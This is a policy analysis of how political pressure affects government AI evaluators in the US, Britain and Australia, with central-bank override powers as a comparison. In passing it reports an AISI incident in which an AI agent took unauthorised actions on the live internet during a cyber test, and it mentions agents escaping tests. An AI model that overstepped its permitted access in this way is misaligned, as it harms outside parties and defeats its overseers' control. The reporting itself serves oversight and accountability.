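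The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. A detailed account of how testers got a model to write a working cyberattack could help a real attacker do the same. But CAISI could have reported how dangerous a model was without explaining how it found out, much as Scale published the scores on DualChem and kept the questions secret.

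One objection came from the president's own party. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd 2026). He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Part of his argument was about China. CAISI's public reports had described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and American businesses could use those reports to avoid unsafe products. If CAISI reports only to the government, those businesses will no longer receive such warnings.

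In the same month, the administration made its most drastic decision about a frontier model, apparently with little influence from its own testers. MeriTalk reported that it forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It had fully lifted the export controls by 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on its abilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

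Politicians who can ignore an evaluator have little reason to tamper with its findings. The temptation grows when those findings start to affect decisions, so a reform that made the centre more influential would also give politicians more reason to control it.

Fall resigned in July. Stanciuc (2026) reported the departure on the 21st in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason for it, so the resignation is poor evidence of political pressure. It left the centre without a permanent head for the second time in about three months, and NIST's director took charge while also running the whole agency.

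### Questions from Congress and an unpublished framework

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials to ask which agencies and officials evaluate the risk of models, which ones decide on the models' release, export and continued use, and what part CAISI plays (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators accepted that the restrictions on Anthropic might have addressed real security concerns, but argued that even justified interventions do harm if the standards behind them are opaque or improvised.

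Khanna then wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August, asking about the lack of a permanent leader and the centre's decision to stop publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release about the letter, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), cites reporting that results on content manipulation were missing from the centre's latest publication. ABC News later reported that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, which is a broader complaint than Khanna's.

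If so, somebody left one category of result out of a published report. This is closer to shaping a verdict than a general halt is, because readers may assume the report is complete. But the reason could have been a scientific problem, such as an unreliable test, or a shortage of staff. It is also unclear what an American administration would gain by concealing Chinese censorship, except perhaps calmer relations with Beijing.

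Meanwhile, the government was completing the voluntary testing framework that the executive order required within 60 days, by 1 August. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working on secret safety measures with the companies. The administration finalised the framework that month but had not published it by September, when a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for its release. The coalition warned that the public would lose trust in the government if nobody could hold it to account for how it governed AI.

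The non-profit Protect Democracy took the matter to court. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the lawsuit on 3 September, along with the allegation that secrecy could be hiding corruption, though nobody has shown that it did. The two sides reached an agreement over the records later that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director, then declined to hand over key documents.

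The same office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and its director had helped stop CAISI's reports. None of this required the power to overrule an evaluator. This small White House office influenced which evaluators saw a model, what CAISI could publish and whether outsiders could read the testing rules, and so affected most of what the public could learn about a model's safety.

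An unpublished framework also makes favouritism hard to detect. Suppose two companies' models get the same score in the classified tests, and officials designate one as a "covered frontier model" but not the other. The first company could complain if it could compare its treatment with public criteria, but if the criteria are secret, it may never learn that it was treated differently. Keeping some details secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. That argument doesn't apply to rules about who makes the designation, whom they must consult and whether they must give reasons. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of information.

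The agencies that run the classified tests are not obviously better protected than CAISI. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, described CISA as "in tatters". The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The NSA has far more resources, but its director serves under the president.

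### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of continuing conversations about the arrangement and insisted on anonymity to protect current staff. The report, published by ABC News, does not identify the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

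Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might be politicising decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. They feared somebody could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre needs money. Its regular budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, and AISI's at almost six times as much. On these figures, a third of the centre's money for the year came from a loan that the executive branch arranged, which is a weak basis for financial independence.

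But the president's favour may not bring the centre much money. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told a House hearing CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", so the centre already had a supporter in the White House. Congress decides the budget, and in January 2026 it increased NIST's funding after the administration had proposed cuts. Some representatives later wanted to authorise far more for the centre, and one draft bill proposed $100 million a year, but Transformer reports that a House procedural rule kept them to a ceiling of $20 million. An informal reporting line would not lift that ceiling, though a president who cared about the centre could press Congress to do so.

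Prominence is a more plausible benefit. In June the centre's work had little effect on what happened to Anthropic's models, and officials who hear directly from the testers may take more notice next time. The timing of the White House's access to results would matter a great deal. A briefing on a report the testers have already signed off gives the president information, but officials who read drafts can ask for softer wording, and staff may start to soften it themselves to avoid being asked.

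There is no public evidence that the White House altered a finding, or that anyone told the testers to change a score, drop a test of a particular American company's model or rewrite a conclusion. The centre also kept some technical strengths. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer described its staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. The centre still published some work, including draft guidance on measuring uplift that NIST issued in November.

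This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. A changed finding would usually come to light when somebody compared the published version with a draft, or with another evaluator's results on the same model. Neither comparison is possible now that the centre no longer publishes its reviews. If the White House had altered a finding in September, the public probably wouldn't know. The centre lacks managerial independence and the freedom to publish, but there is no known evidence that anyone has exploited this to falsify a result.

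### AISI: close to ministers, but still publishing

AISI would not do much better on NASA's three tests. The government chooses its leaders and pays for it, and in July moved it to another department. Its leaders have also been unusually close to prime ministers. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, had earlier advised Rishi Sunak on AI.

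These double roles have a cost. An adviser helps a prime minister to pursue a policy, while an evaluator may have to report that the policy is dangerous. When Leung told Starmer that a risk was tolerable, it would have been hard for anyone else to know whether this was a technical judgement or political advice. But the arrangement also meant that a prime minister could hear about test results from somebody who understood them. Transformer judged AISI more influential within its government than CAISI was in Washington. It also pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. (This may partly reflect American secrecy, since a classified discovery would not appear in a company's public document.)

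AISI looks better on the fourth test. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent Burnham a letter warning about AI and human control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. The next day the prime minister's office posted the letter on the government's website, and AISI posted it on its own.

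Anyone could then read a serious warning from a government evaluator, but this was an easy test of AISI's freedom to publish, because Burnham agreed with the warning. The government released the letter ten minutes after *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), in which Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI. The timing suggests that Downing Street planned to release them together. Nothing public indicates that ministers dictated the letter. But a prime minister can also use an evaluator informally, by publicising the warnings that support a policy and ignoring the rest, which would be misleading even if every published sentence were true.

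An incident in the summer is better evidence of AISI's candour, because the institute soon published an embarrassing account of its own work. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. The institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, disclosed that staff had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and that in ten of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

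AISI has not yet faced a harder case in public, such as a damaging verdict on a model that ministers had just promised to use. The British government has signed partnership agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so such a case could easily arise. If AISI published the verdict promptly and its directors kept their jobs, that would be much stronger evidence of independence than the November letter.

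AISI has also been slow to answer Parliament, despite its closeness to ministers. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne complained that the Commons committee he chairs had asked in July to meet the institute. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and AISI then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Byrne copied the letter to the minister for AI. The delay may have been just poor administration, but it held up a committee gathering evidence for an inquiry into AI. When an evaluator close to ministers is slow to answer Parliament, MPs have less chance to find out whether ministers are influencing it.

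The British case supports part of the argument for bringing CAISSI closer to the president, since AISI has money, prominence and access to the prime minister. But AISI kept publishing as it gained these advantages, whereas CAISSI had already stopped publishing its model reviews when the White House asked its staff to report informally. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell how the closer relationship affects CAISSI's findings.

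### Pressure on private evaluators

A government cannot dismiss the head of METR or Apollo Research, but it can make these organisations' work harder, because private evaluators need customers, permissions and models to test.

Contracts are the most obvious route to control. Scale, which built DualChem with the American centre, also sells services to the Pentagon, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the government. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, and its finding that models usually answered questions with a recognised harmful use was unflattering to the industry. But the administration has shown that it will use its purchasing power in a dispute. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo reported. An evaluator with federal customers could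 reasonably worry about similar treatment. METR is less exposed because it relies mostly on donations.

The government can also put pressure on developers, who choose which outside evaluators get access. Tucker reported in August that technology companies were proposing safety measures partly to keep their federal contracts. A company in that position might well drop an evaluator that annoyed the White House without any official asking it to.

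Licensing would give the government more formal control over auditors. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the American centre license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. There is good reason to require licences, since a developer could otherwise hire an incompetent auditor. But an auditor that loses its licence loses its business. Under the draft, the centre would make that decision, and the White House can remove the centre's head within days. Political influence over the centre could therefore spread to every auditor it licensed. Fixed licence terms, published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

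Some testing also requires a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Evaluators need one to take part in the classified cyber tests, and often to learn what intelligence agencies know about terrorist groups. American courts rarely question the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led CISA during the 2020 election and publicly rejected Trump's claims of fraud. The same order suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, and he left a week later. An AI evaluator whose published findings angered a president could lose its access to classified work in the same way, and evaluators at other firms would see that they risked the same.

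The government can also cut off access to the models. The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals even inside the United States. Unless officials made exceptions, the restrictions would have shut out AISI's British staff and any foreign researchers at private evaluators, regardless of their findings.

Developers have the same power and use it for their own reasons. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, argued in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation of a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. The letter gives only the researchers' side, but outside evaluators do often depend on a few employees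 who can explain an odd result or find a missing log. An evaluator may learn much less once those employees have gone, even if its agreement with the company is unchanged.

Neither a government nor a developer can shut private evaluators out completely once a model is public. The evaluators can pay to use it like any other customer, or run it on their own computers if the developer has released its weights. But for most American frontier models, they would be testing a version with safeguards on, after its public release. They could still publish whatever they found, which CAISI's staff currently cannot do with their reviews of the same models.

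## How evaluators' mandates have changed with governments

A government can also avoid an unwelcome verdict by leaving the risk out of the evaluator's mandate, which sets the questions the evaluator must examine and the purposes it must serve. Britain and the United States have both changed what their institutes examine since founding them in 2023, and the changes have not always coincided with elections.

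### How a missing question changes the answer

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 frontier models a year for their ability to manipulate users into harmful decisions. Five of the models are dangerous in this way, and the test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so the evaluator reports four in an average year. If a minister removes manipulation from the mandate, the evaluator reports none, although the models are the same. To get that result with an override power, the minister would have to set aside four verdicts on named models and explain each decision.

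Changing an evaluator's mandate is less precise than overriding a verdict because it affects every developer. A minister who removes a danger from the mandate to protect one company's model also stops the evaluator from checking competitors' models for that danger. This may still be good enough if the minister wants to protect the whole industry, or if only one company's models have the danger.

If a report contains no warning about manipulation, the public can't tell whether the model passed a test for it or nobody ran one, unless the evaluator lists the risks it did not examine.

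However, every mandate has to leave something out because staff and money are limited, and the harm from an omission depends on who else can do the work. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded Britain's institute, it argued that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. University researchers can check whether a public chatbot gives worse career advice to women, but probably not whether it would help somebody build a nuclear weapon. A government institute therefore leaves a smaller gap if it stops testing for bias than if it stops testing for help with weapons.

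### The United States: from "safety" to "demonstrable risks"

The Biden administration announced the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), its remit covered standards for testing models, as well as ways to authenticate AI-generated content, protect privacy and reduce algorithmic discrimination (software treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex). The institute's May 2024 strategy was similarly broad. It dealt with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). One of its two core principles, as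 NIST summarised them, was that beneficial AI depends on AI safety.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Its definition of such models mentioned biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The revocation ended the reporting requirement but left the institute in place under its old name.

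The mandate changed on 3 June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. He gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), where he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd, because the institute had no regulatory power and worked through voluntary agreements.

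Lutnick told CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of their models. It was also to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, coordinate testing with defence and intelligence agencies, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

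The list omits discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content. Foreign systems became far more prominent. Opposing foreign regulation is also an awkward task for an evaluator, because foreign regulators could cite its findings. If CAISI reported that an American model helped novices make a nerve agent, it would be supplying evidence for rules it had instructions to resist.

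CAISI's evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is not clear what "demonstrable" excludes. On a generous reading, it only means that testers should prefer measurable dangers to speculation, much as the British government hoped in 2023 to make the discussion of AI less "speculative and philosophical". But if CAISI looked only for dangers that others had already shown, it would be late to notice new ones, because somebody usually has to test for a danger before anyone can demonstrate it. Lutnick did not mention loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for it.

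Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial AI, while safety evaluations continued. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours testing, welcomed the centre's focus on evaluations and security vulnerabilities in domestic and foreign models. But the House Science Committee (2026), in a background paper for a hearing, said Lutnick had restructured the institute and its responsibilities. These accounts are compatible, since CAISI kept the tests that matter most for national security and lost most of the rest.

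Its agreements with developers also survived, though CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the government had renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provided for testing models before and after release.

### The Action Plan's instructions

Seven weeks after the renaming, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains two openly political instructions for NIST and its centre, CAISI. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. CAISI was to study whether Chinese frontier models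 repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed the revision of the framework among the plan's measures against perceived ideological bias.

The administration wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but it did not ask CAISI to measure political slant in American models. A developer whose American model had a strong political slant might therefore lose a contract at most, whereas CAISI could publish a finding that a Chinese model repeated government propaganda. There is a security argument for treating a hostile state's propaganda differently, but the effect is that CAISI looks for political distortion only in Chinese models.

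Other parts of the plan gave CAISI more safety work, although the administration had removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which Lutnick had not listed in June. It was also to work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research agency, on two of the main problems in AI safety research: interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and AI control. The plan acknowledged that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this made advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

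CAISI's officials described their priorities differently again in a March 2026 presentation, which listed five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI use across the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list did not make clear that CAISI tested models for dangerous abilities, but the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following month. According to NIST, it also worked with AISI and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems before buying them.

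### A new name for the same tasks

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, identifies it as Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". By 12 October the centre had its present name, CAISSI, very probably because of the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses that name and relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross.

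The center kept its mandate when it was renamed. NIST's mission page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other edits are minor, such as replacing NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

Some technical work continued in public, including NIST's draft guidance on uplift tests. NIST also lists new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI. This topic is closer to loss of control than anything Lutnick named in 2025, and the guidance followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from several tests. The halt to the centre's model reviews evidently had exceptions, since the mission page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, a week after the Wall Street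 Journal reported the halt.

Executive Order 14409 had given the classified tests of cyber abilities to other agencies in June, although cybersecurity remained first among the centre's listed risks. This transfer probably mattered more than any renaming.

### Britain: the same party, a different mandate

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in November 2023 with the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included both safety and security in its remit. One of the institute's four testing priorities was AI's effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy and trust in democratic institutions. The department expected existing harms of this kind to "likely increase" as people used AI more. It also expected the institute to take on more subjects as it grew,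 and allowed it to adjust its activities within the overall mission. A later minister could therefore change the tests without breaking a formal government commitment.

Labour kept AISI's name and priorities after winning the July 2024 general election. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would also legislate to make the institute independent of ministers, but no such law followed.

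Kyle changed the mandate on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. AISI became the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would work more closely with government defence scientists and gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

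That is more plausible than it sounds, because AISI's early published results had mostly concerned cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and the weakness of safeguards, all of which it continued to study. It also continued some research on society. Later in 2025, AISI researchers and university colleagues published a study, with nearly 77,000 participants, of how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Persuasion had been part of the 2023 plan, and research on it continued after the heading it came under was dropped. However, staff and outside researchers could tell from the announcement not to expect much support for work on bias.

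When Andy Burnham, Labour's next prime minister, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the institute kept its name and its list of risks. In November, both Burnham and AISI's directors put more emphasis on human control over AI. Loss of control had been one of the institute's four priorities since 2023, so this was more a return to an original purpose than a new one.

### Australia: an institute without a change of government

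In Australia, Anthony Albanese's Labor government planned a permanent AI advisory body of outside experts, then dropped the plan. In November 2025 the same government announced an AI safety institute instead. The government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* lists its tasks as assessing new AI abilities, sharing information, and advising where the law needs updating. The government also promised that the institute would be able to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, including legal standards of fairness and transparency.

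Labor stayed in government after the May 2025 election, but Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as minister. Husic had favoured new mandatory rules for high-risk AI, while Ayres stressed that existing laws were strong and adaptable. An institute that assesses risks and advises regulators suits Ayres's approach. A new minister from the same party can evidently matter as much as a new government, though an advisory body and a testing institute do different jobs, so one mandate did not simply replace another.

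| Date | Government | Evaluator's name | Risks added | Risks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK, Sunak (Conservative) | AI Safety Institute | Founding list: misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of control | None |
| November 2023 | US, Biden (Democrat) | US AI Safety Institute | Founding list includes unsafe models, discrimination and loss of privacy | None |
| July 2024 | UK, Starmer (Labour) | Unchanged | None | None |
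| January 2025 | US, Trump (Republican) | Unchanged | None | None from the institute's own list; Biden's order repealed |
| February 2025 | UK, Starmer (Labour) | AI Security Institute | Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | Bias and freedom of speech |
| June 2025 | US, Trump (Republican) | CAISI | Hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Discrimination, privacy and authentication of content no longer listed |
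| July 2025 | US, Trump (Republican) | CAISI | Chinese censorship and propaganda; radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Misinformation, diversity and climate change, all from NIST's framework |
| November 2025 | Australia, Albanese (Labor) | Australian AI Safety Institute | Founding list: emerging abilities, breaches of existing law | None |
| July 2026 | UK, Burnham (Labour) | Unchanged | None | None |
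| Autumn 2026 | US, Trump (Republican) | CAISSI | None | None |

### Why the mandates changed

Party politics explains the American removals well. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The terms that NIST had to delete a year later were familiar targets of the same campaign. The party was carrying out a position it had announced before the election, as voters expect, rather than responding to test results.

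The British record does not fit this explanation. The mandate stayed the same when Labour replaced the Conservatives, then changed seven months later with Labour still in power. The change was also the opposite of what one would expect from partisan politics, since a Conservative government had included bias in the mandate and a Labour government dropped it.

Relations with Washington are a more plausible explanation for Britain's change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. On the day of the announcement, at the same conference as Kyle, Vance attacked European limits on free speech and cited a British case. A government worried about offending Trump would have had good reason to say publicly that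 its institute would not deal with speech. But a new name and a joint team with the Home Office probably took longer than three days to arrange, and no public document shows that Washington asked for them. If there was American pressure, allies could also resist it. Australia, another close ally, put "safety" in its institute's name and fairness among its concerns nine months later.

Most of the additions are consistent with a focus on security. Britain added crime and closer work with defence scientists, while the United States added hostile states' AI systems and more kinds of weapon. A focus on security is also a reason to drop other subjects, because testers working on bias are unavailable to work on biological weapons. This argument is stronger for the United States, because Britain's AISI had a budget several times larger than CAISI's and so had less need to choose. But a shortage of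 testers cannot explain why NIST had to remove words from a framework, since a paragraph about misinformation takes no staff time once it is written.

New evidence explains some additions too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made it more important to test foreign models. The escapes of 2026 similarly gave the centre a reason to write guidance on incidents. New evidence does not seem to explain the removals, since neither government published any showing that AI had become less biased or misinformation less harmful, and Britain had forecast in 2023 that such harms would grow.

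It therefore seems most plausible that security concerns and new evidence mostly determined what governments added to evaluators' mandates, while domestic politics in Washington, and perhaps diplomacy in London, had more influence on what they removed. The evidence is limited to three countries and a few years, and governments may also have had reasons they did not publish.

### When a change of priorities hides a risk

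None of these changes was obviously unlawful. No statute fixes AISI's or CAISSI's mandate, and governments routinely decide which dangers deserve public money. A minister who thinks universities can study bias while the state concentrates on nerve agents is making a reasonable choice, even if voters might prefer a different one.

A change to an evaluator's mandate is harder to defend when it is made in response to a test result. Suppose early tests at AISI show that a model gives dangerous medical advice to pregnant women, a week before the health service is due to adopt it. The minister then removes medical advice from AISI's mandate, and the testers stop work. The announcement might be identical to one made a year earlier to save money, but the minister now knows of a danger and has acted to keep others from learning of it.

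Outsiders can rarely see what a minister knew, but they can check whether the government announced the change and its reasons, whether another body took over the subject, and whether the evaluator finished and reported tests already under way. By these standards, Britain's 2025 change was a fairly open shift in priorities. Kyle named the subjects AISI would no longer focus on, and there is no sign that the institute was about to publish a damaging result on bias. But the announcement did not assign those subjects to another evaluator.

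Lutnick was less open in June 2025. Readers can see that his statement dropped discrimination and privacy only by comparing CAISI's new tasks with its old remit, and he didn't explain why those risks no longer needed attention. There is no evidence that CAISI had an adverse finding on either subject, so this is still very different from the pregnant women's case.

The revision of NIST's framework is the most troubling of the changes. Companies use the framework to decide which risks to look for in their own systems, so deleting a risk from it can affect testing far outside the government. The deletion also does not free any testers for more urgent work. The White House did give the instruction publicly, the framework is voluntary, and companies can still test for misinformation. But a company that learns about AI risks mainly from NIST may not think to do so.

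## Reserve powers in other fields: how they are written and how often they are used

Ministers in Britain, Australia and Canada can overrule their central banks on interest rates, but there is no record of any doing so. A supporter of an override power over AI evaluators could argue from this that such powers do little harm. An opponent could reply that the threat of an override may influence decisions even if no one uses the power. Both arguments depend on how the statutes are written, since a power that lapses after three months is very different from one with no end date.

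### Overrides, directions, call-ins and appeals

Suppose the imaginary model that helps novices with a bioweapons task has failed a legally required evaluation, and the government wants it released. A minister with an override power could replace the evaluator's verdict. The override would be a reserve power if the law allowed it only in named exceptional circumstances, such as a war.

A power of direction lets a minister tell a public body how to do its work, usually before the body reaches a verdict. A minister might instruct an AI evaluator to test for cyber risks first, or to consider economic benefits in every case. Some statutes forbid directions about individual cases, a restriction that would stop a minister from ordering the evaluator to pass a particular model.

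A call-in power lets a minister take a case away from the body that would normally decide it. In England, the government can call in a planning application and decide it instead of the local council, so there is no council decision to overrule.

The losing party normally starts an appeal. The developer would ask a court or tribunal to review the verdict, and the minister might have no part in the case.

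Lawmakers and journalists don't use these labels consistently. They often call Australia's override an emergency power, for example, but the statute doesn't require an emergency.

### Britain: extreme circumstances and a three-month limit

After the Bank of England was nationalised in 1946, the Treasury had a general power to direct it. Parliament gave the Bank responsibility for monetary policy in 1998 and, according to the Bank's account of its charter, excluded monetary policy from that power. A much narrower power replaced it in that area.

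Section 19 of the Bank of England Act (*Part II Monetary Policy*, 1998) allows the Treasury to direct the Bank on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require it. The Treasury must consult the Bank's governor, who has no veto, and then make an order and lay it before Parliament. The order lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days. Even an approved order ends after three months, though the section does not expressly forbid the Treasury from making another.

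The Bank's statutory objectives do not apply while an order is in force. Otherwise the law might require its officials both to keep prices stable and to follow an instruction that would raise them.

The safeguards are weaker than they look. The Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme, so unless a court finds that judgement unlawful, the test restrains ministers mainly by making them defend it in public. An order also takes effect before Parliament votes on it, and the 28-day limit excludes any period when either House is adjourned for more than four days. An order made on the first day of a six-week recess could therefore last ten weeks without a vote.

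There is no record of the Treasury making such an order, even during the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic.

### Canada: the Coyne affair and the directive power

Canada acquired its override after a government that lacked one tried to remove the central bank governor. *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* (Chant, 2022) describes how Governor James Coyne tightened monetary policy in the late 1950s to control inflation. This was unpopular, and Coyne made matters worse by criticising the government's economic policies in a series of speeches. The opposition blamed the government for the Bank's policy, but the government denied responsibility.

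In 1961 the government tried to remove Coyne. Its pretext was a decision by the Bank's directors to more than double the pensions of former governors. It introduced a bill declaring the governor's post vacant, and its large majority in the House of Commons passed it. The Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, gave Coyne a hearing and sided with him. Coyne then resigned, and in a statement called the Senate's verdict a vindication and hoped it would deter later governments from using similar methods (Coyne, 1961).

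The government may have been partly right about interest rates. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2010) found the case against Coyne "not proven", but identified a brief period when monetary policy was excessively tight. The law gave ministers no orderly way to change that policy, so the dispute turned to Coyne's pension and honour.

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, proposed a clear division of responsibility. The Bank would run monetary policy in ordinary times, but a government that disapproved of the policy would have both the right and the duty to direct the Bank. Parliament enacted the proposal in 1967, and it is now section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). If the finance minister and the Bank still disagree after consulting each other, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive. The directive must be in specific terms and apply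 for a specified period. The government must publish it at once and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament returns if it is not sitting.

The Bank has to comply, and Chant adds that a governor unwilling to do so would have to resign. But the Act doesn't require an emergency or a vote in Parliament, and it doesn't limit the length of the specified period. The main restraint is publicity, which Chant expects would put the government on the defensive. By 2022 no government had issued a directive, though a former governor, John Crow, suggested that a government had considered doing so at least once.

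### Australia: a repeal that Parliament abandoned

Australia's override also followed a dispute. During the 1930s Depression, the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to increase public spending, but the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money. The government had no legal means of overruling it.

Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* now provides a reserve power for when the government and one of the Reserve Bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". They must first try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Governor-General, acting on the government's advice, may then determine the policy by order, and the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for it.

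In Australia, each House of Parliament must receive the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement within 15 sitting days. Neither Britain nor Canada requires the government to publish the central bank's side of the argument. The Australian clause is otherwise looser than the British one, because it sets no end date and requires no vote in Parliament.

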